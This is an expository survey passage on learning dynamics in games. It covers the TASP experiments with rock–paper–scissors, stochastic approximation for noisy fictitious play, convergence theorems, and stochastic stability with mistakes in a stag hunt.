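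In one example, the equilibrium probabilities of the three actions are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, and the TASP is about 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37. Someone who recorded only how often people chose each action could easily conclude that the players had learned the equilibrium. This may explain why average prices in some pricing experiments came close to the equilibrium predictions even though prices kept cycling.

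The two predictions can also be far apart. Benaïm and colleagues add a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock–paper–scissors. Dumb is not a best response to any single action, but the equilibrium in their example gives it 85% probability. The cycle uses only the other three actions, so the TASP gives Dumb zero probability.

Forgetting does not lead the players to (D, D) in the four-action game. A player's belief in D still falls whenever the opponent chooses another action, so both earlier proofs remain valid. But forgetting does increase the effect of mistakes. With δ = 0.9, seven accidental choices of D in a row raise the opponent's belief in D above 1/2, no matter how long the game has lasted. If both players make these mistakes at the same time, they play D from then on.

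### People in unstable games

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, tested these predictions in the laboratory with two versions of rock, paper, scissors with a fourth action, Dumb. In the unstable game, a win paid 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable game, these payoffs were 150, 60 and 0. In both games, Dumb paid 90 against any other action and 0 against itself, and the other actions paid 20 against Dumb. The only equilibrium in either game is to choose Dumb half the time and each other action one sixth of the time. Fictitious play converges to this equilibrium in the stable game but leads to a cycle that excludes Dumb in the unstable one.

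The main experiment had 144 subjects, in groups of 12. A computer matched them at random in each of 80 rounds and told them what everyone in the group had chosen. Half the subjects earned money at 2.5 times the rate of the others. They chose Dumb with these frequencies:

| Game | Rate of pay | All rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | High | 26% | 36% |
| Unstable | Low | 37% | 44% |
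| Stable | High | 38% | 43% |
| Stable | Low | 42% | 43% |

The equilibrium is the same in both games, so it cannot explain why well-paid subjects chose Dumb less often in the unstable game. Stability under learning does predict a difference in this direction. Yet 26% is far from the TASP prediction of zero, and Dumb became more common over time in the unstable game, although it should have become rarer. In additional sessions of 160 rounds with high pay, the long-run estimate for the unstable game was still significantly below one half.

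The subjects also do not seem to have used fictitious play. When Cason and colleagues fitted a general learning model to the data, the best estimates put almost no weight on the payoffs that unchosen actions would have earned. This suggests reinforcement of the kind Cross proposed, but simulated learners of that kind behaved similarly in both games. The experiment is therefore evidence that instability affects behaviour, but it does not make clear how.

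In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, an earlier experiment by Jim Engle-Warnick and Ed Hopkins, fixed pairs of subjects played stable and unstable games with three actions each. Average play was close to equilibrium in all of the games, but the data contained strong cycles.

### Players who extrapolate trends

In Shapley's cycle, each player responds to where the opponent's frequencies have been, although it is clear where they are heading. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan proposed in 2005 that players should respond to a forecast instead. If q is the vector of the opponent's current frequencies, a player responds to

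q + γ dq/dt

where γ determines how far ahead the player extrapolates. To match fictitious play, in which frequencies change more slowly as the rounds accumulate, t is the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Extrapolation can stabilize the equilibrium of Shapley's game. Suppose the players smooth their best responses by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(12u), where u is its expected payoff. Without extrapolation, a small deviation from the equilibrium grows like e^t, or in proportion to the number of rounds. If γ is 1/4 and the players measure the trend exactly, the deviation shrinks like e^(−2.5t). The players in effect forecast the frequencies they would see after about 28% more rounds, so each reacts to a shift in the other's play before it is complete.

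Shamma and Arslan prove that with exact measurements of the trend, players can always reach an equilibrium in this way. With estimated trends, they derive conditions for convergence from nearby starting points, and their simulations converge in both Shapley's and Jordan's games. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs. Continuous rules that use only a player's own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour cannot converge in every game, but rules that also use trends draw on more information.

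Extrapolation would not lead all players to (D, D) in the four-action game. Players who start close to the equal mixture of A, B and C and think D very unlikely would settle near that mixture. They would each earn about 1/3 per round, less than the average of 1/2 on the cycle they had left and much less than the 1 they could each earn if both chose D.

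## Noisy fictitious play in a coordination game: what stochastic approximation proves

Ordinary fictitious play has no randomness, so the players' initial weights determine every later round. Fudenberg and Kreps proposed a version with random shocks to payoffs, known as smoothed or stochastic fictitious play. The shocks make choices random, so a player's choice probabilities can converge to those of a mixed equilibrium. They cannot do so under the ordinary rule, because players choose one action with certainty in each round.

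Suppose a large group plays the matching game, which pays 1 for a match and nothing otherwise. In each round one member chooses A or B, knowing the share x of all earlier choices that were A. A has an expected payoff of x and B of 1 − x. If each payoff also receives an independent shock with a suitable distribution, the member chooses A with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2x − 1)))

This is the logit rule. At β = 0, a member chooses each action with probability 1/2, and as β grows, the rule approaches an exact best response. With β = 4, a member chooses A with probability 0.69 if the share is 0.6 and 0.98 if the share is 1.

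### From random steps to a differential equation

Let xₙ be the share of A after n choices, and let a be 1 if the next choice is A and 0 if it is B. The new share is (n xₙ + a)/(n + 1), so

xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = (a − xₙ)/(n + 1) = [F(xₙ) + U]/(n + 1)

where F(x) = p(x) − x is the expected part of the change, and U = a − p(xₙ) is noise that averages zero whatever has happened so far. Stochastic approximation removes the noise and studies the differential equation

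dx/dt = F(x)

in which round n corresponds to a time of about log n.

The noise can be removed because the steps shrink fast enough to limit the total noise but slowly enough to add up to infinity. The variance of U is at most 1/4, so the noise in all rounds after round n adds up to a random amount with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). This bound is 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the process has unlimited time to follow the equation. One unit of time takes it from round 100 to round 272, or from round 10,000 to round 27,183.

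Benaïm and Faure (2010) make this precise in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*. Over any fixed length of time T, the largest gap between the random path and the solution of the equation that starts from the same point goes to zero as the starting time grows. This requires F to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate, and the noise to be moderate. If the noise is bounded, the steps can shrink more slowly than 1/n, for example like 1/√n.

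To find the steady states, let m = 2x − 1, which is the lead of A over B as a fraction of all choices. The condition p(x) = x becomes

m = tanh(2m)

The solutions are m = 0 and m ≈ ±0.958, so the steady states are x ≈ 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The slope of F is +1 at the middle state, so it is unstable, and −0.83 at the outer two, so they are asymptotically stable. If x is 0.6 at round 100, for example, the equation takes it to about 0.72 by round 272.

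The outer steady states are not exactly Nash equilibria, because the shocks lead some people to choose the less popular action. *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) calls them Nash distribution equilibria. They approach Nash equilibria as the shocks shrink. With β = 10, the upper one is already at 0.99995.

### Where a random path can end up

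A path that follows the equation closely over every stretch of fixed length need not follow any single solution forever, because small errors can add up. An ε-chain allows for these errors. It follows the equation for at least one unit of time, then jumps a distance of less than ε, and repeats this any number of times. A point is chain recurrent if, for every ε above zero, some ε-chain starting there leads back to it.

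A set is internally chain transitive if the equation's paths never leave it, forwards or backwards in time, and if for every ε an ε-chain inside the set leads from any of its points to any other. Steady states and cycles both have this property. The limit set of a process consists of the points to which it keeps coming back arbitrarily closely. Michel Benaïm proved in 1996 that, with probability 1, the limit set of a bounded stochastic approximation process is connected and internally chain transitive. Equivalently, the limit set contains no smaller attractor, where an attractor is a closed set that draws in every path starting near it.

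In the matching game, 0.6 is not chain recurrent. A traveller who starts at 0.6 or above is at about 0.72 or higher after one unit of time, so a jump of less than 0.1 cannot bring them back to 0.6. The same argument excludes every point except the three steady states. The limit set must be one of these states, so the share of A converges with probability 1.

The theorem has to use chain recurrence because a random process can follow paths that no solution of the equation follows. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, illustrate this with a motion that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single steady state. Every solution converges to that state, but the state is not Lyapunov stable, and noise can push the random process past it and start another lap. Suppose the speed near the steady state is proportional to the distance from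 it, and the steps are 1/n. The equation alone would bring the process within about 1/n of the steady state by round n, but noise typically leaves it about 1/√n away, so it eventually crosses to the far side and moves off again. Every point of the circle is chain recurrent, and the process can keep visiting all of them.

### How early choices decide the outcome

The share of A does not converge to 1/2 in the matching game. If the choices so far are balanced, the next one gives A or B a small lead, which then grows under the equation. The share converges to 0.02 or 0.98, and the first few choices largely determine which.

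Suppose the record starts with one choice of A and one of B, so that each outcome has probability 1/2. One can find the probability of ending at 0.98 from other records by working backwards from later rounds, as with the gambler's walk:

| Choices of A so far | Share of A | Probability of ending at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 55 of 100 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
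| 5,050 of 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.96 |

A single choice therefore moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.87. The last two rows have equal probabilities because A's lead is the square root of the number of choices in both. For large n, the probability is close to Φ(m√(3n)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If A's share is 0.55 after 1,000 choices, the chance that A eventually loses is less than one in a million.

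Early chance also decides the long-run share in a Pólya urn, but for a different reason. The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. At each step someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. The probability of adding an A equals the current share of A's, x, so p(x) = x, F is zero everywhere, and every share is a steady state. After n draws, the number of A's drawn is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. The share converges with probability 1 to a limit uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

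If the first ball drawn from the urn is an A, A's final share exceeds 1/2 with probability 3/4, compared with 0.87 in the matching game. An early lead in the urn lasts only because each new ball changes the shares less than the one before, and nothing opposes or enlarges it. In the matching game, people respond to an early lead by adding to it.

Benaïm and Hirsch describe the frequencies in fictitious play as a generalised urn process, in which the probability of adding each kind of ball can be any function of the current shares. The long-run behaviour depends on that function. If β is 2 or less in the matching game, people respond so weakly to the record that 1/2 is the only steady state. The share converges to 1/2 from every start, so early choices have no lasting effect.

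### What is possible and what has probability zero

Two general theorems cover the stable and unstable steady states of such processes. Both use the concept of a diffuse game, in which the shocks give every action profile positive probability. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that if a game is diffuse in every state and F is Lipschitz, the process converges to each attractor with positive probability. An attractor can be an asymptotically stable steady state or a cycle.

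In the matching game, each action has a probability of at least 0.018 in every round, whatever the record. A long enough run of B choices can therefore bring any record close to the lower steady state, and from there the process has a positive probability of staying nearby forever. Neither outcome is ever certain, but the probability of moving to the lower steady state can be tiny. If the share of A is 0.979 after 1,000 choices, B has to make up a deficit of 958 choices to draw level, and its probability starts at 2% per round.

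The other theorem concerns linearly unstable steady states, where some small deviation grows exponentially. The process converges to such a state with probability zero if the game is diffuse there and F is twice continuously differentiable nearby. Benaïm and Hirsch derive this from a 1990 result by Robin Pemantle, which requires the noise to push the process in every direction.

Benaïm and Faure's proof of a related result shows why the noise doesn't cancel out. In any period of fixed length, the noise has a fair chance of moving the process about 1/√n away from the unstable state. The equation then carries it further away, and later noise is too weak to reliably bring it back. The chance of moving that far and the chance of not being brought back both stay above a fixed level however large n is, so the process eventually escapes.

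If the shocks are small enough, the four-action game built from Shapley's example has a stable steady state near (D, D) and a separate attracting set near the cycle. By the attractor theorem, players starting from any record then have a positive probability of ending up at each. Small shocks therefore do not guarantee the efficient outcome, but players who start on the cycle are no longer certain to stay there.

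The shocks have a more helpful effect in the Fudenberg–Kreps game, where two players want to choose different actions but, without shocks, can choose the same action in every round. Suppose both use the logit rule with β = 4 and their shocks are independent. The steady state where both choose each action half the time is linearly unstable. Benaïm and Hirsch's theorems imply that the players converge with probability 1 to one of the other two steady states, where one player chooses A 98% of the time and the other chooses B 98% of the time, so they choose different actions in about 96% of rounds.

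Convergence is certain in that game because each player has only two actions. The state consists of two numbers, one share for each player, so it moves in a square. The differential equation shrinks any area in the square by a factor of e^(−2t). This rules out cycles, because the area inside a cycle would stay the same. Benaïm and Hirsch use this to prove that, in perturbed games with two players and two actions each, the frequencies converge with probability 1 if F is Lipschitz and there are at most countably many steady states. The joint frequencies converge too. If the shocks are independent, they converge to those of players who choose independently, so the perfect correlation in the original example disappears.

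### Converging beliefs and recurring bad actions

Players can keep making bad choices even when their beliefs converge. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that if the frequencies converge to a diffuse equilibrium, every action profile, including the worst one, occurs infinitely often with probability 1. This is because the probability of each profile approaches a positive number, so its sum over all future rounds is infinite.

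In the matching game with β = 4, two members who choose separately after the group has settled at 0.98 will fail to match about 4% of the time and will both choose B about once in 2,200 rounds. These frequencies never fall, because the rule keeps β constant however much experience the group gains. Whether choosing B is a mistake depends on what the shocks represent. If the shocks are real changes in payoffs, a member who chooses B prefers it in that round.

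### Cycles that survive the noise

With three players, convergence can depend on how large the shocks are. Benaïm and Hirsch study Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 for success and −1 for failure. In the only steady state, every player chooses heads with probability 1/2, whatever the size of the shocks.

For the logit rule, their conditions imply a boundary at β = 2, because small deviations from the steady state grow at a rate of β/2 − 1. The frequencies converge to 1/2 with probability 1 if β is below 2, and with probability 0 if β is above 2, in which case they approach one of finitely many cycles. Because time in the equation is the logarithm of the number of rounds, each lap takes many times as many rounds as the one before, about 38 times as many when β is just above 2.

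Only the noisier players' frequencies reach equilibrium. Players who respond more accurately to the record of past play overreact to changes that the others have already begun to reverse. Shocks of the right size therefore restore convergence here, but they also make each player's choices less responsive to payoffs.

### Convergence from every starting point

To prove global convergence, one needs to know all the internally chain transitive sets, not just the steady states. Hofbauer and Sandholm find these sets for several classes of games, using Lyapunov functions for some and a property called monotonicity for the others.

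Their first step is to replace random shocks with a cost. They prove that a player with random payoff shocks chooses each action with the same probability as a player who has no shocks but maximises

expected payoff − V(y)

where y is the player's mixed strategy and V(y) is a fixed cost that discourages extreme strategies. This works for any distribution of shocks that has a positive density everywhere and gives smooth choice probabilities. For the logit rule, V(y) is 1/β times the sum of y ln y over all actions.

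In the matching game, the cost gives the Lyapunov function

L(x) = ¼[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] − ½[x² + (1 − x)²]

The second part is minus half the average payoff of a group in which a share x chooses A. L falls along every solution of the equation until the solution reaches a steady state. L is −0.423 at the middle steady state and −0.505 at the outer two, which are its minima. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a similar function for any potential game, using the players' shared payoff.

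In potential games, a Lyapunov function alone does not guarantee that every chain recurrent point is a steady state. If there are infinitely many steady states, small jumps between them may let an ε-chain move uphill and return to a point that is not a steady state. Hofbauer and Sandholm rule this out by assuming that the shocks have a sufficiently smooth distribution. If F is also twice continuously differentiable and no steady state is on the borderline between linear stability and instability, the process converges with probability 1 to a linearly stable steady state.

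For two-player zero-sum games, a Lyapunov function comes from adding up how much each player could gain by switching to the strategy that maximises their payoff minus its penalty. The players' actual payoffs cancel in this sum, as they do in the duality gap, and the remaining function has a single minimum. The frequencies therefore converge to the same point from every start, and the players' choice probabilities converge with them. In matching pennies with shocks, each player's probability of heads settles at a fixed value instead of switching between 0 and 1.

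Logit shocks also change the behaviour of the zero-sum games in which Moon proved that ordinary fictitious play never settles. In Moon's simplest example, Row's frequency of A keeps swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4 without shocks, but with logit shocks there is only one steady state. Swapping the labels A and B for both players leaves the game unchanged, so Row must play A and B equally often in that steady state. Row's frequency of A therefore converges to 1/2.

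Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove convergence to a single point for symmetric games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. Such a strategy mixes over every action and earns a higher payoff against each nearby strategy than the nearby strategy earns against itself.

### Games where higher actions encourage higher actions

Supermodular games (games with strategic complementarities) need a different argument because no general Lyapunov function is available for them. Advertising is an example if each firm's spending makes advertising more profitable for its rivals.

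Hofbauer and Sandholm instead compare two solutions of the differential equation. If at some time every player's frequencies lean more towards higher actions in one solution than in the other, they do so at all later times. In systems with a strong form of this property, there are no attracting cycles and almost every solution converges to a steady state. If there is only one steady state, the random process converges to it with probability 1.

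When there are several steady states, solutions from a small set of starting points may not converge to any of them. Hofbauer and Sandholm give an example with at least five players in a ring, each earning 1 for choosing the same action as the next player and 0 otherwise. The differential equation has two stable steady states, near the two profiles in which everyone agrees, and the boundary between their basins can contain a cycle. With five players and logit choices, the mixed steady state becomes unstable even to perturbations within the boundary when β exceeds about 6.5, and most solutions that start exactly on the boundary then approach a cycle.

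Random shocks should push the players off such a boundary, but existing theorems did not cover every case because they required the boundary to be smoother than Hofbauer and Sandholm could show it to be. Benaïm and Faure removed this requirement. They proved that the process converges with probability zero to any of a broad class of unstable sets, and that smoothed fictitious play therefore converges to equilibrium in supermodular games in full generality. In the ring, unlike in Jordan's game, noise prevents the players from following the cycle forever.

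### Strict equilibria under regularised learning

It is sometimes possible to determine which equilibria are locally stable without a Lyapunov function or monotone structure. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, do so for a large family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader. These algorithms, which include exponential weights, maximise accumulated payoff minus a penalty on extreme strategies. In their setting, each action's score is a sum of payoff estimates, which may be noisy, multiplied by a learning rate.

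An equilibrium is asymptotically stable in a probabilistic sense if, for any probability below 1, players who start close enough to it stay near it and converge to it with at least that probability. Giannou and colleagues prove that an equilibrium has this property if and only if it is strict. This holds whether players learn what every action would have earned or see only their own payoff. In the second case, they must keep trying all their actions, at a rate that falls over time. For example, the learning rate could shrink like n^(−0.75) and the probability of experimenting like n^(−0.4).

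Near a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium actions earn more than the alternatives on average. The players' scores therefore drift in favour of those actions, while the shrinking learning rate keeps the accumulated noise small. Convergence is still not certain, because unlucky payoffs could move the players away from the equilibrium permanently.

A mixed equilibrium fails because the actions a player mixes have equal expected payoffs but usually different realised payoffs. In the matching game, suppose a player uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and currently chooses A with probability 1/2. If the opponent plays A, then A would have earned 1 and B nothing, so the player's probability of A rises to 0.525. If the opponent plays B, that probability falls to 0.475. So a single round moves it out of any neighbourhood of 1/2 that contains neither value.

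This is consistent with the convergence of smoothed fictitious play in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is mixed. Smoothed fictitious play responds to average payoffs with a fixed amount of noise, so a single late round hardly changes a player's choices. Regularised learners respond to accumulated payoffs, so even a slight difference in average payoff between two actions can eventually make them choose one almost all the time. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves that, under smoothed best-response dynamics, mixed equilibria with a property called local uniform stability attract players who start nearby, whatever smooth and strictly convex penalty they use. If an equilibrium lacks uniform stability, then for some penalties the players do not settle there.

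The result of Giannou and colleagues is purely local, because strictness does not determine the size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction. It also leaves open what happens in games without any strict equilibrium, such as Shapley's original game, where no Nash equilibrium can be stable and attracting for these learners.

### Where the differential equation is not enough

The limit theorem depends on steps that shrink to zero. With constant steps, which some reinforcement learners use, the noise never dies out and the process can leave any neighbourhood in which noise remains. One can then study its stationary distribution instead. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* reports that, for cooperative equations, the process spends almost all its time near steady states as the constant step gets smaller. In cooperative equations, an increase in one variable never slows the growth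 of another.

*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (Chasparis, 2017) also studies the stationary distribution, for reinforcement learners who occasionally choose an action at random. As these choices become rarer, the distribution concentrates on pure profiles in any game with positive payoffs. This result requires no Lyapunov function, but it does not establish that the profiles are Nash equilibria. Persistent noise can also favour one stable equilibrium over another in the long run.

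Another difficulty is that the noise may vanish at the boundary, where some action has probability zero. Hopkins and Posch discuss a game in which two players each choose between an action that always pays 2 and one that always pays 1. Both use a reinforcement rule with a step of about 1/(nC) in period n. Under the differential equation, both players converge to the better action whenever they start with a positive probability of choosing it. But if C is below 1, the learning process has a positive probability of converging to a corner where at least one player always chooses the worse action.

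The chance of trying the better action can shrink too fast for the process to leave an unstable corner, as in the example of the investors who divide a fund between two traders. The cumulative rule of Laslier and colleagues never converges to these corners, although its differential equation has the same stable and unstable points. The equation alone therefore does not determine whether a process avoids an unstable point on the boundary.

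In other games the theorem applies, but the equation is too complicated for the theorem's conclusion to be useful. *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) proves that the limit sets of many popular learning algorithms are internally chain transitive. These sets can be cycles that contain no equilibrium, and slight changes to a game can create such cycles. In more than two dimensions, the limit sets can also be chaotic, and there is no general method for listing them all.

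Even a complete list of the possible outcomes would not give their probabilities. In the matching game, one can calculate these probabilities because the state is a single number. For games with many players or actions, the theorems usually show only that each attractor has positive probability, which could be 0.9 or one in a billion.

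## A stag hunt with rare mistakes: the better stable equilibrium is abandoned

In the noisy matching game, the group eventually stays near one of two stable states because its record keeps growing. But players who respond only to the latest round and keep making occasional mistakes eventually leave any equilibrium. In the long run, they can spend almost no time at a stable equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff than the alternative.

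Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) established this in *Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run Equilibria in Games*. A stag hunt illustrates their result. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are strict equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives both players a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium.

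Suppose 20 players pair up at random in every round, and each chooses an action before knowing their partner. A player chooses the best response to what the other 19 did in the previous round with probability 1 − ε, and mistakenly chooses the other action with probability ε. If k of the other 19 hunt stag, hunting stag gives an expected payoff of 4k/19 and hunting hare gives 3, so stag is the best response when k is at least 15.

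### Five mistakes against sixteen

Without mistakes, the number of stag hunters in one round determines what happens next:

| Stag hunters now | What the players see | Stag hunters next round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | Everyone sees at least 15 others hunting stag | 20 |
| 15 | Stag hunters see 14 and switch; hare hunters see 15 and switch | 5 |
| 0 to 14 | Everyone sees at most 14 others hunting stag | 0 |

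All-stag and all-hare are therefore both absorbing. The group returns to all-stag immediately after up to four simultaneous mistakes, but five lead it to all-hare. Going from all-hare to all-stag takes 16 mistakes, or 15 if the players don't all reconsider at the same time, because a hare hunter may then switch to stag before any stag hunter gives up. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives a general formula for that version, which yields 5 mistakes to leave all-stag and 15 to leave all-hare.

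When ε is positive, any number of players can err in the same round, so the chain can move from any state to any other in one step. No state is absorbing any more, and by the convergence theorem the chain has exactly one stationary distribution.

There are 15,504 ways to choose five players out of 20, so for small ε the group abandons stag with a probability of about 15,504ε⁵ per round. It abandons hare with a probability of about 4,845ε¹⁶. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so the time it spends near all-stag, relative to all-hare, is about

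4,845ε¹⁶ / 15,504ε⁵ ≈ 0.31ε¹¹

| ε | Average rounds until the group abandons stag | Average rounds until it abandons hare | Long-run share of rounds in which all 20 hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 389 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 731,000 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 65 billion | 2.1 × 10^44 | 98% |

In nearly all the remaining rounds, a few players hunt stag by mistake while hare is still the best response. As ε goes to zero, the stationary probability of all-hare goes to 1 and that of all-stag goes to 0.

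A state is stochastically stable if its stationary probability has a positive limit as ε goes to zero. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) calls a state uniquely stochastically stable if that limit is 1, as it is for all-hare. All-stag is asymptotically stable without mistakes but is not stochastically stable. Weidenholzer describes such states as "medium-run-stable".

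In a related model that Peyton Young published in 1993, new players replace the old ones every round. Each new player looks at a random sample of recent rounds, best-responds to it, and occasionally errs. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (Aurell and Karreskog, 2020) compares this to buying a house, where bidders know something about earlier sales but did not take part in them. If players sample 10 of the last 30 rounds of the stag hunt, three mistakes in one role can start a move away from stag, whereas a move away from hare requires eight, so Young's model also selects hare. The mistakes need not occur together, as long as a later player could sample all of them.

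### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call an equilibrium of such a game risk-dominant if its action is the only best response to an opponent who chooses each action with probability 1/2. Against this opponent, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2 on average, so hare is risk-dominant. Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, point out that, equivalently, a player loses more by deviating alone from the risk-dominant equilibrium than from the other one. A player who deviates from all-hare loses 3, and one who deviates from all-stag loses 1.

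Mailath and colleagues prove that, in large populations, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria. Fewer than half the players have to err for the group to adopt the risk-dominant action, while more than half have to err for the group to abandon it. The payoff at the better equilibrium matters only because it affects how many mistakes each switch takes. If a shared stag were worth 7 instead of 4, the group would abandon stag after 12 mistakes and hare after 9, so it would spend nearly all its time hunting stag.

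### How long the group takes to switch

With ε = 0.01, a group that starts at all-stag takes 731,000 rounds on average to abandon it, or about 2,000 years at one hunt a day. After 10,000 rounds, the probability that the group has never left all-stag is about 98.6%.

Theorems usually give only the order of such a waiting time, which here is ε^(−5), or 10 billion rounds. The true average is much shorter because many different sets of five players could make the mistakes. The order describes how the wait grows as ε falls, so when mistakes become ten times rarer, the wait becomes about 100,000 times longer.

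Larger groups take longer still. Among 100 players, 25 must err in the same round to upset all-stag, which takes about 8.5 × 10^26 rounds on average when ε is 0.01. Over any realistic horizon, such a group stays in the equilibrium where it starts. According to Weidenholzer, Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem and gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which so many people use that independent mistakes would hardly ever replace it with a better design.

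A smaller ε concentrates the stationary distribution more tightly on all-hare, but it also lengthens the time before that distribution describes the behavior of a group that starts at all-stag.

### Hunters who meet only their neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that this conclusion depends on who meets whom. History largely determines play in a large population where everyone can meet everyone, but mistakes can change the outcome much sooner if players meet only a few neighbours.

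Suppose the 20 hunters stand in a circle and each meets one of the two adjacent hunters at random. A hunter with one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so a single hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the best response.

Now one hunter in an all-stag circle switches to hare by mistake. If the hunters reconsider one at a time in random order, there is a 2/3 chance that a neighbour reconsiders before the mistaken hunter does and also switches to hare. Each of them then has a neighbour hunting hare, so neither wants to go back, and the hunters on either side of them want to switch too. Hare spreads around the whole circle without any further mistakes.

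One mistake can therefore upset all-stag, however large the circle. Upsetting all-hare takes 10 mistakes among 20 players, because the mistakes must break up every pair of adjacent hare hunters. With ε = 0.01, at least one of the 20 players makes a mistake every five or six rounds on average, so the players abandon stag after tens of rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had subjects repeatedly play a three-player coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. A later experiment, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, found that the size of the neighbourhood on a circle made no difference in the long run.

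Neighbours may not have this effect if players can choose where to play. Weidenholzer reports that, in models with several locations, players move away from hare hunters instead of copying them, so groups can reach the efficient equilibrium. If some players cannot move, they may remain in the worse equilibrium.

Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that imitation can favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when players meet at random. Suppose all 20 hunters copy whoever earned the most in the previous round. Two mistakes can upset all-hare, because if the two mistaken stag hunters happen to meet, they earn 4 and everyone else copies them. Upsetting all-stag takes at least ten mistakes, since every one of the ten pairs must include a hare hunter.

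### When mistakes are more common in some states than in others

So far, we have assumed that players are equally likely to err in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that this is hard to justify, particularly if the "mistakes" are experiments. Players at all-stag have little reason to experiment because they already earn the highest payoff in the game, while players at all-hare might experiment in the hope of earning more.

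Suppose mistakes have probability ε when at most 15 players hunt stag, and the smaller probability ε^a when 16 or more do. The probability of leaving all-stag is now proportional to ε^(5a), while the probability of leaving all-hare is still proportional to ε¹⁶. All-stag is uniquely stochastically stable if a is greater than 16/5, or 3.2, because the five mistakes needed to leave it are then less likely than the 16 needed to leave all-hare.

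Bergin and Lipman prove that, if mistake rates can vary freely between states, small mistakes can select any stationary distribution that the process has without them. In the stag hunt, this includes all-stag, all-hare and every mixture of the two. Suppose the mistake rate is zero at all-stag but positive everywhere else. All-stag is then absorbing and eventually has probability 1. If the rate is instead zero only at all-hare, all-hare eventually has probability 1. Shifting the rates gradually from one case to the other moves the stationary distribution continuously, so it passes through every mixture. They extend this argument to any number of equilibria with a fixed-point theorem.

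Their result requires the mistake rates to go to zero at different speeds. If mistakes stay 1,000 times rarer at all-stag than at all-hare as both rates fall, mistake counting still selects all-hare.

Data on mistakes may not be enough to determine which assumption is right. Suppose an observer finds a mistake rate of 0.1 when the group hunts hare and 0.0001 when it hunts stag. With ε = 0.1, the rate of 0.0001 equals both ε⁴ and ε/1,000. As ε goes to zero, the formula ε⁴ selects all-stag, while ε/1,000 selects all-hare. At the observed rates, the group would spend about 99.95% of the long run near all-stag, but starting from all-hare, it would take about 3 trillion rounds to get there.

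Van Damme and Weibull reply with a model in which players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care. A player who would lose l by making a mistake chooses the mistake probability ε that minimises

εl + δv(ε)

where v(ε) is the effort needed to keep the probability down to ε, and δ is the weight the player gives to effort. Avoiding mistakes completely would take infinite effort. For v(ε) = ε − ln ε, the best choice is ε = δ/(δ + l). If δ is 0.01, this is about 0.0099 at all-stag, where a mistake costs 1, and 0.0033 at all-hare, where it costs 3. All-hare is then harder to leave for two reasons, because it takes more mistakes and each mistake is less likely.

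As δ falls, the two probabilities shrink at the same speed and their ratio approaches 3, so mistake counting remains valid. Van Damme and Weibull prove that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in Young's model too, under regularity conditions on the disutility of effort. In their example that violates these conditions, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives but may not be the only one. Kolstad argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that the result comes from assuming that players focus on the payoffs they would lose, not from this disutility.

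This reply works if deviations are accidents, because people plausibly take more care when an accident would lose them more. It is less convincing if deviations are experiments. Van Damme and Weibull themselves accept that people may experiment less when their payoffs are high, which is the pattern that can preserve all-stag.

Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi offer a different defence in *Contagion and state dependent mutations*, for players who interact with neighbours. In the circle of 20 hunters, suppose mistakes have probability ε^a at all-stag and ε elsewhere. Leaving all-stag takes one mistake, which has probability of order ε^a, while leaving all-hare takes ten mistakes, which together have probability of order ε¹⁰. All-hare therefore remains stochastically stable for any a below 10. In a circle of 1,000 hunters this limit rises to 500, so for any fixed a, all-hare is stochastically stable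 if the circle is large enough.

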